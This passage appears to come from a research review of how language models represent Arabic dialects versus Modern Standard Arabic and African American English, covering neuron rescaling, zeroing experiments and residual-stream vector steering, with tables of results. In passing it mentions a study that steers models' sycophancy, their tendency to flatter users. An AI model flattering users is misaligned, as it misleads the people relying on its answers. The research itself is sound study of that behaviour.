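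The contrast between dialects and distinct languages is probably more reliable. Sallouh and colleagues used only four or five components in their analysis of languages, which should have made the languages harder to separate, yet they still separated better than the dialects did. However, the two analyses used different texts, and both sets of results come from the same two models.

How separable dialects are across layers also depends on the model. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they stayed about equally separable throughout. In ArabianGPT, which was trained mostly on Arabic, they were easy to separate until the later layers, where separability dropped sharply. Training mostly on Arabic does not seem to guarantee that a model represents Arabic dialects more cleanly.

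### Why averages separate when tokens do not

The maps and the token-level results are compatible because averaging removes variation between tokens. To illustrate how strong this effect is, suppose that MSA tokens average 0 on a made-up coordinate and Egyptian tokens average 1, and that both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The best rule for a single token is to call it Egyptian if its value is above 0.5.

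| What we average | Standard deviation of the average | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| One token | 1 | 69% |
| One sentence (9 tokens) | 0.33 | 93% |
| Ten sentences (90 tokens) | 0.11 | More than 99.9% |
| 12,000 sentences (108,000 tokens) | 0.003 | Practically 100% |

The ratio Λ is below 1 for 31% of single tokens, and the normalized mutual information for single tokens is about 0.11. Both values are close to what Sallouh and colleagues measured in mGPT, although they had 26 varieties rather than two. The two averages over 12,000 sentences are more than 200 standard errors apart, so a plot of the averages would show two distinct points even though the individual tokens overlap heavily.

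Tokens in the same sentence are not independent, so averages become precise more slowly than in the table. But averaging over thousands of sentences still leaves very little noise, so a dialect direction can be found even though tokens overlap. A clear direction does not mean that each token is clearly dialectal, since many words are common to both varieties.

In English, too, the differences are small but detection is reliable. Elle (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, gave nine models the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. In all nine, a linear classifier identified the variety at least 99% of the time from the activations at the point where the model gave its answer. By then the model had processed the whole problem, so many words could contribute evidence. The task was also easier than Sallouh and colleagues' because it involved only two varieties.

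In a separate experiment, Elle averaged the activations for each text at every layer and measured the cosine similarity between Standard American English and five other varieties of English. The similarity was low at the input, rose quickly in the middle layers and fell again near the output. This is consistent with Tang and colleagues' view that the middle layers hold a shared representation, and with the late position of most Arabic dialect neurons.

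Translations into other languages produced the same curve, as did texts with random characters dropped or swapped, so the curve is not specific to dialect. Among the changes to the reasoning problems that preserved meaning, the African American English versions stayed closest to the originals in the last layer, but they reduced accuracy by 3.09 percentage points, compared with 0.04 to 1.23 points for the translations and the character noise. Anisotropy gives even unrelated texts a high cosine similarity, so a small remaining difference can matter a great deal for behaviour.

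### Does MSA dominate the dialects?

Models that default to MSA might do so because they process every dialect through an internal representation of MSA. Shani and Basirat examine a similar hypothesis for whole languages, that a model processes other languages by implicitly translating them into the one most common in its training data.

Sallouh and colleagues tested whether the models routed dialects through MSA, using a dominance score that measures the average probability assigned to a variety across tokens from all the others. Such routing would give MSA a high score and the other varieties low ones. With 26 varieties, an even distribution gives each a score of 1/26, or about 0.038, and all the scores stayed close to this at every layer. The result held after they removed function words and punctuation, about a fifth of the corpus, and when they cut up to the first 60% of each sentence.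 Three further models also showed no strong dominance.

The absence of MSA dominance is a fairly consistent result, but nobody has demonstrated that the test is sensitive enough to detect such dominance. Sallouh and colleagues point out that on distinct languages the share of tokens leaning towards a competitor rose sharply in the middle layers, and conclude that the method can detect such an effect. But Shani and Basirat's method did not find one language dominating the others there, so the rise shows only that the method detects tokens leaning towards other languages in general, not that it would detect one variety attracting all the rest. Holmström and colleagues also give reason to suspect that a rise of this kind can be an effect of anisotropy. Sallouh and colleagues themselves call their findings exploratory.

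Elshabrawy and colleagues seem to say the opposite, arguing that dialects are too entangled with MSA and that MSA's dominant representation makes them harder to generate. They asked four models to rewrite MSA sentences in the dialects of 25 cities and scored the results with chrF++. This metric measures how many character and word sequences an answer shares with a human version, on a scale of 0 to 100. All four models did poorly, including the largest, a 30-billion-parameter model built for Arabic.

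In plots of the activations, the better of these models separated the dialects more clearly. But scores also tended to be higher when the cosine distance between dialect and MSA was smaller, especially in the early and middle layers, which suggests that some closeness to MSA helps. The pattern for ordinary distance was more complicated. With only four models, it is hard to draw firm conclusions.

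The stronger evidence is an intervention on Gemma 3 1B, a small model that Elshabrawy and colleagues fine-tuned to translate between MSA and the dialects in both directions. They trained a linear probe to distinguish MSA from everything else and used its weights to define an "MSA subspace", the part of the activation space in which the probe finds MSA. They then added a penalty to the usual training loss:

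total loss = language-modelling loss + 0.01 × average length of HP

H stands for the model's activations, and P projects them onto the MSA subspace, so the penalty is large when the activations have a large component in that subspace. Since training changes the activations, the researchers periodically retrained the probe and updated P.

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the penalty raised dialect scores by 2.0 points on average and by 4.9 points for Cairo. Dialects already far from MSA, such as those of Tunis and Beirut, gained least, as the hypothesis predicts. The model's MSA got worse. These gains are evidence that reducing the MSA component helps a model learn to write dialect. However, the training data was a small corpus of short travel phrases, and almost any constraint on a model can reduce overfitting to such a corpus. A penalty on a random subspace of the same size would be a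 useful control for this effect.

The two studies conflict mostly in their wording. Sallouh and colleagues use "dominance" to mean that dialect tokens systematically look more like MSA than like their own dialect. Elshabrawy and colleagues are concerned with overlap with MSA, which can be harmful even if it is no greater than the overlap among dialects. A model could have 26 thoroughly mixed varieties, with none at the centre, and still write better Egyptian after training reduced its MSA component.

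The two groups disagree about why models default to MSA. Elshabrawy and colleagues attribute it to an oversized internal representation of MSA. Sallouh and colleagues think the cause is something else, perhaps the amount of MSA in the training data, its standardized spelling, or a bias toward common token sequences during generation. Their evidence does not settle this, because they measured activations while the models processed given sentences, not while the models generated text. The two groups also tested different models. A direct test would be to compute the dominance scores of Gemma 3 1B before and after fine-tuning with the penalty.

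The MSA subspace is also distinct from a dialect direction. A difference of means gives most weight to the coordinates whose averages differ most, whereas a probe gives most weight to those that separate the varieties reliably. Suppose the Egyptian and MSA averages differ by 2 on one coordinate, where tokens have a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 on another, where the standard deviation is 1. The difference of means is (2, 1), which points mostly along the first, noisier coordinate. If the two coordinates vary independently, the best linear classifier divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of (0.02, 1), almost entirely on the second. Holmström and colleagues found language identity largely outside the directions of highest variance, so the two methods may well pick out different parts of the activation space in real models too.

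### What else the direction contains

Formality is the most obvious candidate, as it was for the neurons. Nearly every matched pair sets formal MSA against casual dialect, so averaging over the pairs does not remove that difference. Elozeiri and colleagues report that the third axis of their maps does not follow geography and may reflect register (level of formality). They also found that adding the direction lowered ratings of MSA formality at every layer where it raised ratings of dialect quality. They take this as confirmation that the direction changes the register and does not introduce unrelated artefacts. The same pattern would also appear if much of the direction were a general shift from formal to casual Arabic.

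Comparing dialects partly solves the problem. If the Cairo and Rabat directions come from the same sentences, subtracting one from the other cancels the MSA averages and any casualness the two dialects share, leaving the difference between Egyptian and Moroccan. But this would also remove real dialect features that most dialects share, such as the relative pronoun *illi*, where MSA has *alladhi*. Formality and dialect are so closely linked in Arabic that it may not be possible to separate them completely.

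The choice of text also affects the direction. Elshabrawy and colleagues give the MADAR sentence "How much does the breakfast cost?" in five varieties. MSA has *kam taklifat al-iftar*, Egyptian *bikam al-fitar* and Gulf Arabic *bikam al-riyuq*. The subtraction removes the shared topic of breakfast but not the different words for "how much" and "breakfast". Tourists often ask about prices, so a direction averaged over their phrases probably gives extra weight to words for prices, rooms and travel directions.

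At least part of what the direction captures applies outside tourism. When Elozeiri and colleagues removed the travel phrases from their test prompts, leaving wiki text and song lyrics, adding the direction still improved the scores in both models for all four dialects.

Spelling is harder to rule out. Sallouh and colleagues note that MADAR has relatively few writers for each dialect, so some apparent dialect differences may be the writers' personal habits. If most of the Cairo translators spelled a common word in the same unusual way, that spelling would become part of the "Egyptian" direction. Researchers could check this by computing the direction from some writers' sentences and testing it on sentences by other writers.

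Dialect and standard text also differ in how they are tokenized. Tokenizers are trained mostly on standard varieties, so they tend to split dialect words into more pieces. Elshabrawy and colleagues found this for Arabic in the tokenizers of all the model families they examined. Even when they trained a tokenizer on a single dialect, it often split Modern Standard Arabic about as efficiently as that dialect, or more so. Part of the dialect direction may therefore reflect only this extra splitting. Averaging over tokens to get the sentence vector can magnify the effect, because a word split into three pieces counts three times.

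Elle tested the role of tokenization in English by splitting the reasoning problems into single-character tokens for all nine models, so that both varieties were divided in the same way. The classifier still identified the variety with 86.4% to 99.6% accuracy, so word splitting is not the only thing that separates the two varieties inside the models. Differences in words and spelling remain under character-level tokenization and could still explain the result. A similar experiment on Arabic would compute the dialect direction under character-level tokenization and check whether it still points the same way.

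## Steering by rescaling neurons

Once researchers have identified dialect neurons, they can change those neurons' activations while the model writes and observe the effect on the text, without changing the model's weights. Most of the evidence that this works comes from experiments on whole languages. Those experiments mainly added to the activations or fixed them at a set value, whereas Elozeiri and colleagues multiplied them. If dialects seem harder to steer than languages, this difference in method may be part of the reason.

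### Four ways to change an activation

A neuron with activation a and output vector v adds av to the residual stream. An intervention that changes the activation to a′ changes the stream by (a′ − a)v.

| Operation | New activation | Change in the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 0 | −av |
| Multiply by α | αa | (α − 1)av |
| Add a constant b | a + b | bv |
| Fix at a typical value c | c | (c − a)v |

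Setting a neuron's activation to zero mostly tests whether the model relies on it. The other operations can strengthen a neuron, and they differ in how they treat its response to the current token. Multiplication scales the response, so a neuron that is barely active on a place name stays barely active. Adding a constant raises the activation by the same amount on every token. Fixing the activation discards the response, so the neuron has the same value on a place name as on a dialect verb.

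In models where the activation is the product of a gate and a second number, doubling either number doubles the product, but the effect of adding a constant also depends on where researchers add it. Adding it to the product adds a constant multiple of v, while adding it to the gate alone adds a multiple of v that depends on the second number, which varies from token to token and can be negative.

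### Language neurons in 2024

Tang and colleagues weakened and strengthened language neurons in LLaMA-2 70B, a 2023 model trained mostly on English. They asked it open-ended questions in six languages and had GPT-4 grade the answers from 1 to 10. In one experiment, they set the activations of a language's neurons to zero. In another, they raised the activations to their average for that language and counted how often the model answered in the language of the question.

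| Language | Grade, no change | Grade, own neurons at zero | Right language, no change | Right language, neurons raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 4.30 | 2.46 | 87% | 99% |
| French | 4.19 | 2.50 | 73% | 90% |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.01 | 81% | 93% |
| Vietnamese | 3.70 | 2.74 | 60% | 97% |
| Indonesian | 4.16 | 2.84 | 40% | 99% |
| Japanese | 2.86 | 1.84 | 79% | 100% |

Zeroing random neurons changed no grade by more than 0.26, so the damage came from the particular neurons on the lists. However, zeroing the Spanish neurons also lowered the grade for French to 2.57, almost as low as zeroing the French neurons did, and zeroing the French neurons lowered the grade for Spanish to 2.29.

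The last two columns are the nearest parallel to the Arabic problem, since LLaMA-2 often replied in the wrong language just as ALLaM replies in MSA. Raising the neurons largely fixed this but improved the quality of the answers much less. Quality scores rose by 0.51 points in Spanish and by less in four other languages, and fell slightly in Vietnamese. In one example, Tang and colleagues silenced the Spanish neurons, raised the Chinese ones and asked a question in Spanish. The model answered in fluent Chinese, except for the opening English word "Time".

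In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) fixed neurons at their median value for the target language. For each of six languages, they chose the 1,000 neurons whose activity best predicted that a text was in the language and the 1,000 whose activity best predicted that it was not. They also counted units outside the hidden layers of the feed-forward blocks as neurons, which gave about 1.36 million in Llama2 7B, compared with the roughly 352,000 that Tang and colleagues count in those layers.

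They gave each model only the marker that begins a text, had it generate 100 texts, and used an automatic classifier to identify the language. The table gives the average share of texts in the target language. Tang and colleagues also used the BLOOM and Llama2 kinds of model, and XGLM was another multilingual model of the period.

| Model | No change | Only neurons active for the language | Only neurons inactive for it | Both |
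|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3% | 80.3% | 38.5% | 88.3% |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3% | 55.0% | 59.5% | 92.7% |
| Llama2 7B | 14.5% | 15.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% |

The two small multilingual models switched language readily. Llama2 switched much less, with its rate rising from 0% to 50% for Chinese but only from 2% to 7% for French. The classifier did not measure the quality of the text, and one of the Spanish examples from XGLM is a list of South American countries that keeps repeating.

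Neurons that are normally inactive for a language turned out to be important for steering toward it. In BLOOM, fixing only the neurons associated with the absence of Chinese produced Chinese 89% of the time, compared with 1% for fixing only those associated with its presence. LAPE would probably miss such neurons, because it gives a poor score to, for example, a neuron that fires on every variety except Egyptian.

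### Adding, replacing and stored values

By 2025, researchers had begun to compare the operations directly. Gurgurov and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in 21 languages, and tried to make it answer in another language without telling it to. They either added a neuron's average activation for the target language to its current activation, or replaced the current activation with that average.

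When Gurgurov and colleagues steered the neurons with the lowest 1% of LAPE scores, addition produced the target language 30.5% of the time and replacement 23.1%. Also silencing the neurons for the language of the question raised these rates to 42.3% and 35.7%. With silencing and a larger set of neurons, from the lowest 5%, the rates were 55.4% for addition and 42.8% for replacement. The researchers think addition does better because it disturbs the model's internal representations less, which is plausible because replacement discards each neuron's response to the token. However, the test was narrow, with only six short questions, and languages with little training data remained hard to produce.

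Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, compared interventions using values stored in advance with interventions using values taken from the sentence the model was processing. They gave models an incomplete factual sentence in one language and measured the probability of the correct ending in that language and in a target language. Their score is the share of sentences for which the intervention made the target-language ending more probable relative to the original-language ending. Some results for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, starting from Indonesian sentences, are below.

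| Target language | Fixed at stored maximum | Fixed at stored median | Fixed at the sentence's own maximum | The sentence's own maximum added | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 100% | 100% | 96% | 95% | 85% |
| Chinese | 100% | 100% | 48% | 44% | 14% |
| Thai | 100% | 100% | 42% | 42% | 1% |
| Tamil | 100% | 100% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Malay | 48% | 56% | 31% | 32% | 38% |

The stored values, taken from text in the target language, worked almost everywhere. The values taken from the Indonesian sentence itself, where Tamil neurons presumably had little to respond to, almost never worked for Tamil. SeaLLMs-v3, a model built for Southeast Asian languages, gave the same 1% for Tamil. The figures were higher in Gemma2, at 51% and 46%.

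The score is generous because it counts any movement, however small, so 100% does not mean that the model would have written in the target language every time. Even setting the French neurons to zero moved the balance towards French in 85% of sentences, which is hard to interpret as steering.

The Malay results are the most relevant to dialects because Malay and Indonesian are so similar. Steering with stored values moved the balance towards Malay only about half the time, and Rahmanisa and colleagues suggest that the models struggle to tell the two languages apart. SeaLLMs-v3 did better with the stored maximum, reaching 86%, but reached only 53% with the median. Perhaps neuron steering can separate closely related languages only when the model has been trained on a lot of text from their region.

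In their translation experiment, they asked models to translate from English, sometimes without naming the target language, and scored the results with BLEU, which measures word overlap with a human translation on a scale of 0 to 100. For French, the 7-billion-parameter SeaLLMs-v3 scored 0.3 when the prompt did not name the language, and fixing the French neurons at their stored maximum raised this by 24.7 points. When the prompt did name French, the model scored 30.5, and the intervention lowered the score by 1.4 points. In this case, fixing the neurons had roughly the same effect as naming French in the prompt, and did not improve the quality of the French.

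### What happens when neurons are silenced

Silencing the MSA neurons in an Arabic model that overproduces MSA does not determine which variety the model will produce instead. When Tang and colleagues set LLaMA-2's neurons for Simplified Chinese to zero, the model answered a question in a mixture of Traditional Chinese and English.

Gurgurov and colleagues studied this fallback more systematically by putting 70 English questions to Llama-3.1-8B while silencing the neurons for more and more languages. Without its English neurons, the model answered in Spanish, French and occasionally Russian. When they silenced French too, it answered mostly in Russian, with some Italian, Spanish and Arabic. After they also silenced Spanish, Italian and Portuguese, it used Russian, Arabic and Chinese. When they then silenced German, Russian and Arabic, it used Thai, Vietnamese and Chinese. Some answers remained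 in English, Spanish or French despite the silencing. Mistral-Nemo behaved similarly, with a slightly different order of fallback languages.

By analogy, an Arabic model without its MSA neurons might switch to the dialect it produces best, switch to English, or continue in MSA. Getting Egyptian specifically would also require steering the model towards Egyptian.

It is also uncertain how much models depend on the neurons LAPE selects. Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, zeroed such neurons in LLaMA2-7B and ran standard benchmarks in English, Chinese and Vietnamese. English accuracy fell from 45.79% to 45.76% and Chinese from 34.7% to 34.1%, while Vietnamese rose from 37.2% to 38.3%. Zeroing as many random neurons gave lower accuracy in all three languages. Le and Li conclude that a neuron can be active for a language without being necessary for it.

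One proposed method selects neurons by tracing the model's output backwards to see which neurons contributed to it. Zeroing the Vietnamese neurons it selected reduced Vietnamese accuracy to 22.3%, but also reduced English accuracy by 10.6 points and Chinese by 6.5, so these neurons were hardly specific to Vietnamese. Zeroing the Chinese neurons it selected harmed Chinese performance less than zeroing random neurons did.

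*Decodable But Not Detachable* (August 2026) suggests a different explanation for the weak LAPE results. Like LAPE, its method selects neurons by their activity, but it uses the average size of the activation instead of how often the neuron fires, and the effects were very large. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. For each kind of text, they zeroed the 2% of neurons most selective for it and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token, after subtracting the effect of zeroing random neurons.

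On the matching kind of text, the loss rose by an average of 1.82 nats in the smallest model and 3.37 in the largest, where the increase divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 29. On the other kinds of text, the average change was at most 0.06 nats in either direction. In Mistral-7B, zeroing the Chinese neurons raised the loss by 8.58 nats on Chinese and 0.01 on English.

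An intervention can still work when its neurons are selected by activity. Predicting Chinese text requires the right characters at every step, whereas a multiple-choice benchmark mainly requires understanding the question and picking a letter. Neurons that help a model write a language could therefore be essential for predicting text and nearly irrelevant to the benchmark. The number of neurons may matter too, since Tang and colleagues divided 1% of neurons among seven languages, while these experiments removed 2% for each kind of text.

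The same method failed for academic subjects. A simple classifier identified the subject of a question from the activations more than 85% of the time, but none of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had more than 60% of its activity in one of four subject areas. For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons passed that threshold. Zeroing the neurons most selective for a subject reduced accuracy on that subject by 12 to 18 points and on the others by 3 to 8. The loss on the matching subject was at most 2.4 times the loss on the others.

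*Decodable But Not Detachable* attributes the contrast to the training data. Chinese and English text consist of largely different tokens, so training on one mostly leaves the parameters for the other unchanged. Biology and physics questions share most of their words and grammar, so training on either changes many of the same parameters. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it by training models on data with more or less overlap. They also measured accuracy for subjects and next-token prediction for languages, so the sizes of the two effects are not directly comparable.

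Even the well-separated neurons had side effects. Zeroing the code neurons reduced accuracy on mathematical word problems written in English by 16 to 24 points more than random zeroing did. In the Llama model, zeroing the Chinese neurons reduced accuracy on the same problems by 10 points. The test had only 150 problems, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but the drop from zeroing the code neurons was large in all three models.

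The study tested no dialects. Its explanation suggests that dialect neurons should be easier to remove cleanly than those for academic subjects, but harder than those for languages such as Chinese or Spanish, because varieties such as Egyptian and MSA have many tokens in common. One could test this by zeroing the Cairo neurons in ALLaM and measuring next-token prediction on matched Egyptian, Moroccan and MSA sentences.

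### The Arabic update rule

Elozeiri and colleagues strengthen some neurons and weaken others with a single multiplication. At each step of generation, a neuron's activation a becomes

ã = λa

where the factor λ depends on which list the neuron is on:

| Neuron | Factor λ | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|
| Selected for the target dialect | α, above 1 | Strengthen the target dialect |
| Selected for MSA | γ, below 1 | Weaken MSA |
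| Selected for another dialect | γ_comp, below 1 | Weaken competing dialects |
| All others | 1 | None |

The first factor, α, is the amplification factor. Suppose the target is Egyptian, α is 2 and both suppression factors are 0.9. An activation of 1.5 then becomes 3.0 in a Cairo neuron and 1.35 in an MSA neuron, and stays at 1.5 in a neuron on none of the lists.

They tuned the three factors on Egyptian and Moroccan, changing one at a time. With both suppression factors at 0.9, amplification had by far the clearest effect. ALLaM did best at an amplification factor of 2.0. Above that, the automatic judge's ratings dropped sharply, especially for fluency and coherence. In Fanar, the ADI2 score kept rising with the amplification factor, but the judge's ratings showed only a modest improvement in dialect authenticity and, at the highest values, a loss of fluency and coherence that ADI2 did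 not reveal. They chose 4.0 for Fanar because this loss was greater at 5.0.

Suppressing the MSA neurons gave no consistent gain in either model, and strong suppression could make ALLaM less fluent and coherent, especially in Egyptian. Suppressing the neurons of competing dialects did not reliably help either. The final experiments therefore used only amplification.

This contrasts with Gurgurov and colleagues' results, where silencing the source language raised the success rate of addition by about 12 percentage points. MSA and the dialects may share so much that an MSA neuron also contributes to Egyptian sentences, in which case weakening it would damage the Egyptian too. Alternatively, Kojima and colleagues' results suggest that LAPE may not select the neurons worth turning down.

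The formula is a poor way to distinguish competing dialects whose neuron lists overlap heavily. If Fanar's Cairo (Egyptian) and Beirut (Lebanese) lists overlap as much as its average pair of dialects, they share about 2,200 of the roughly 3,100 neurons on each. When steering toward Egyptian and away from Lebanese, the formula would both amplify and suppress these shared neurons. If amplification takes priority, as the order of the cases in the formula suggests, the formula suppresses only the minority of Lebanese neurons that are not on the Egyptian list. If suppression takes priority, it weakens most of the Egyptian list.

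Tuning one factor at a time could also miss settings that work only in combination, such as strong amplification with moderate suppression. But neither kind of suppression consistently helped at the chosen amplification, so a large gain from tuning the factors together seems unlikely.

### A nearly silent neuron

Multiplication has a limitation: it barely changes an activation that is already close to zero. Suppose an Egyptian neuron has an activation of 1.5 when the text so far is Egyptian and 0.02 when it is MSA. These values are invented, as is the constant of 1.5 in the last two rows.

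| Operation | Starting at 0.02 | Starting at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 2 | 0.04 | 3.0 |
| Multiply by 4 | 0.08 | 6.0 |
| Add 1.5 | 1.52 | 3.0 |
| Fix at 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Doubling has a large effect on an active neuron at 1.5 and almost none on a quiet one at 0.02, while adding 1.5 has the same effect on both. Raising the quiet neuron to 1.5 by multiplication would take a factor of 75, and the same factor would raise the active neuron to 112.5. Many current models use activation functions that allow slightly negative values. If the quiet neuron's activation is negative, multiplication pushes the residual stream further from the dialect, for example by doubling −0.1 to −0.2.

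Each word a language model generates becomes part of its context, so a small difference at the start can grow. If the user writes in Egyptian, some Egyptian neurons are already active. Amplifying them makes an Egyptian word more likely, and that word helps keep the neurons active for the next one. If the user writes in MSA, the neurons are barely active, so multiplying their activations has little effect. The answer then begins in MSA, which activates the neurons no more than the prompt did. Multiplication could therefore reinforce a dialect that is already present but be unable to start one, which is the pattern Elozeiri and colleagues found when they tried both kinds of prompt.

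The Arabic study did not test this hypothesis. The results for Tamil give it some indirect support, because values taken from the current sentence failed where stored values succeeded. But Rahmanisa and colleagues did not try plain multiplication, and the same sentence-based values worked well for French, which shares an alphabet with Indonesian. Arabic dialects share more with MSA than French does with Indonesian, so their neurons may be more active on an MSA prompt than Tamil neurons are on an Indonesian one.

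Fanar's need for a higher amplification factor is at least compatible with the idea. Without intervention, Fanar answers Egyptian prompts almost entirely in MSA, so its Egyptian neurons may well be less active than ALLaM's as it writes those answers. The higher factor could also have other causes, such as differences in the size of the models' activations and output vectors.

Another explanation is that the selected neurons encode too little of the dialect to start it, however strongly they fire. Researchers could separate the two explanations by recording the activations of the Cairo neurons on MSA prompts and then fixing those neurons at their average values for Egyptian text, as Tang and colleagues did for languages. If the model began to answer in Egyptian, multiplication would have been the obstacle. If it still answered in MSA or produced broken text, the neurons would be the more likely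 limitation.

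## Steering by adding a direction

Vector steering adds a dialect direction to the residual stream. Unlike multiplication, it does not depend on neurons that are already active. Researchers have used it to move models towards Arabic dialects and African American English (AAE).

### The update and its settings

At a chosen layer, Elozeiri and colleagues replace the residual-stream vector h of each new token with

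h_new = h + αv

Here v is the dialect direction for that layer, and α is the steering coefficient. The later layers process the altered vector as usual. The user must choose the layer, the coefficient and the number of tokens to steer.

The Arabic study does not rescale v, so an α of 1 moves an average MSA activation exactly to the dialect average, and a higher α overshoots it. In the earlier made-up example, where MSA tokens averaged 0 and Egyptian tokens 1, an α of 2 would move a typical MSA token to 2 and a typical Egyptian token to 3, a value that only about 2% of real Egyptian tokens exceed. Overshooting may help overcome a strong tendency to write MSA, but it also gives the later layers inputs that were rare in training.

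Coefficients from different studies are hard to compare. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of residual-stream vectors varies considerably with depth and between families of models, so the same α can be negligible at one layer and overwhelming at another. Its solution is to measure the strength relative to the activation itself:

h_new = h + α‖h‖v̂

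The vector v̂ is the direction scaled to length 1, and ‖h‖ is the length of the current activation, so an α of 0.1 always adds a vector one tenth as long as the activation. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026), which steers models towards whole languages, also scales its directions to length 1 but leaves out the factor ‖h‖. The added vector then has the same length at every layer, but its length relative to the activations varies. Activation sizes can also differ greatly between models. In experiments on sycophancy, models' tendency to flatter users, *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tried coefficients of 500 to 5,000 in a Gemma model but only 50 to 500 in a Qwen model, whose activations were smaller.

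There is no reliable way to calculate the best coefficient in advance. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) analyses difference-of-means directions mathematically but still calls the choice "largely heuristic". It recommends finding the strength at which the output clearly degenerates, then choosing the value below it that produces the desired property most strongly while keeping the loss of quality within a fixed limit. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) similarly picks the layer and coefficient that express a trait most strongly while keeping coherence above a minimum.

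Elozeiri and colleagues instead chose the settings with the highest average rating from the automatic judge, where a two-point gain in authenticity can hide a one-point loss in fluency.

### Tuning for Arabic

They fixed the coefficient at 2 and added the Egyptian and Moroccan directions one layer at a time. In Fanar, both the judge's ratings and ADI2 peaked with steering around layers 19–24 of 42. In ALLaM, the ratings were roughly the same at most depths, while ADI2 rose with depth, most sharply at the final layers. This may be because a vector added near the output directly raises the probability of dialect words, which the ADI2 classifiers detect, but leaves few layers to fit those words into a good sentence.

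Steering works best at layers well before the late ones where most dialect neurons sit. A direction added at layer 20 could still work partly by activating dialect neurons in later layers. Researchers could test this by recording those neurons during vector steering, then holding them at their unsteered values to see whether the dialect disappears.

Elozeiri and colleagues next tried coefficients from 1 to 5. For Fanar's Egyptian, ADI2 and the judge's ratings improved together, with no clear conflict even at 5. ALLaM's Egyptian became less coherent at high coefficients when they steered at layers 19–21. Moroccan was more sensitive in both models. In ALLaM, its ADI2 was highest at layer 19 with a coefficient of 5, where the judge's ratings were falling. In Fanar, ADI2 and the ratings also conflicted at high coefficients beyond layer 22. Choosing settings by ADI2 alone would therefore have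 produced worse Moroccan.

| Target dialect | ALLaM: layer | ALLaM: coefficient | Fanar: layer | Fanar: coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian | 20 | 2 | 23 | 3 |
| Moroccan | 19 | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Saudi and Syrian | 20 | 2 | 20 | 2 |

They did not tune Saudi and Syrian separately, but used layer 20 because it had worked well for the other two.

The last setting is how long to keep steering. ALLaM's scores stopped improving after the first 10 to 20 tokens, which fits the idea that a model keeps writing in dialect once some is in its context. Fanar's ADI2 rose steadily with the number of steered tokens, but steering a whole Moroccan answer gradually lowered its ratings. Elozeiri and colleagues settled on steering 30 tokens for both models, out of a maximum of 128. This limit probably makes Fanar's Egyptian answers less dialectal than they could be, as longer steering did them no visible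 harm.

Steering may still affect ALLaM's output after it stops. Transformers normally store intermediate results for earlier tokens and use them, through attention, to generate later ones. The results stored for the steered tokens still carry the effect of the added vector. Feeding the first 20 words as plain text to an unsteered copy of the model would show whether the words alone are enough to keep it in dialect.

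Elozeiri and colleagues reused the same benchmark prompts across all their experiments, so they seem to have tuned the Egyptian and Moroccan settings on the prompts they later used for the final scores. This tends to make the results look a little better than they would on new prompts. *Playing Devil's Advocate* reduced this problem by tuning its coefficients on one half of the questions and testing on the other.

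### Preference for Standard American English

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) applied vector steering to another pair of varieties and to larger models. It first measured whether models favour Standard American English even when the preceding text is in AAE. One example begins with "But I ain't doing no dishes," and offers two continuations, "Imma stay in my room" and "I'm going to stay in my room". Five of the six models preferred the second.

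The researchers took tweets of at least ten words from a collection that earlier work had attributed to African American users based on location and social networks. Gemini 3 Flash translated each tweet into Standard American English and then translated the result back into AAE. After removing 16 failures, they had 17,479 triplets, each with an original tweet, a standard translation and a back-translation. Three native speakers checked a sample of 1,000 triplets for meaning and naturalness.

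To test continuations, the researchers split each standard sentence near the middle, at a point where the meaning shifts, and used word alignment to find the matching point in the AAE tweet. This gave a context and a continuation in each variety. They tested six instruction-tuned models with 14 to 70 billion parameters, all released in 2024 or early 2025: Phi-3-Medium, Phi-4, Mistral-Small-3.1, Gemma-3, Llama-3.1 and a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

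In a forced-choice test, the model sees a context and picks the better of two continuations. The researchers also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model finds a text more predictable, and a log-probability bias. If s and a are the standard and AAE contexts, and S and A are the continuations, the bias for one tweet is

bias = [log P(S|s) − log P(A|s)] + [log P(S|a) − log P(A|a)]

The first bracket is the model's preference for the standard continuation after a standard context, and the second is the same preference after an AAE context. Suppose the first is 30 and the second is 5. The bias score is then 35, and the model prefers the standard in both cases. If the second were −2 instead, the model would correctly prefer AAE after an AAE context, but the score would still be 28. A positive score therefore shows a stronger preference for the standard, but the model may still follow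 the context.

The standard continuation was more predictable for all six models, even after an AAE context. When forced to choose a continuation after an AAE context, four models picked the standard one 55% to 70% of the time, and Gemma-3 picked it 37% of the time. The DeepSeek model was close to 50% whichever variety came first. The four models that favored the standard continuation still did so when asked for the "most stylistically consistent" continuation instead of the best one.

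Part of this preference may come from who wrote the text rather than from its dialect. People wrote the AAE tweets, with typing errors and irregular capitals, while a language model wrote the standard versions. In one pair, the AAE continuation is "When Im On Hold for less Then 1 Minute it Would Hang Upp." and the standard one is a tidy sentence with the same meaning. Text written by a language model is likely to be easier for other language models to predict. Comparing the standard versions with the corpus's back-translations, which are machine-written AAE, would help check this by keeping the type of author constant.

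### Grammatical triggers

The researchers also sorted the tweets by four classes of grammatical markers and averaged the log-probability bias for each class, to see which features of AAE were associated with the strongest preference for the standard variety.

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Auxiliary | "we was", "finna" (about to) |
| Aspectual | "he be working" (he works habitually) |
| Preverbal | "she done finished" |
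| Syntactic | "ain't nobody", "can't nobody" |

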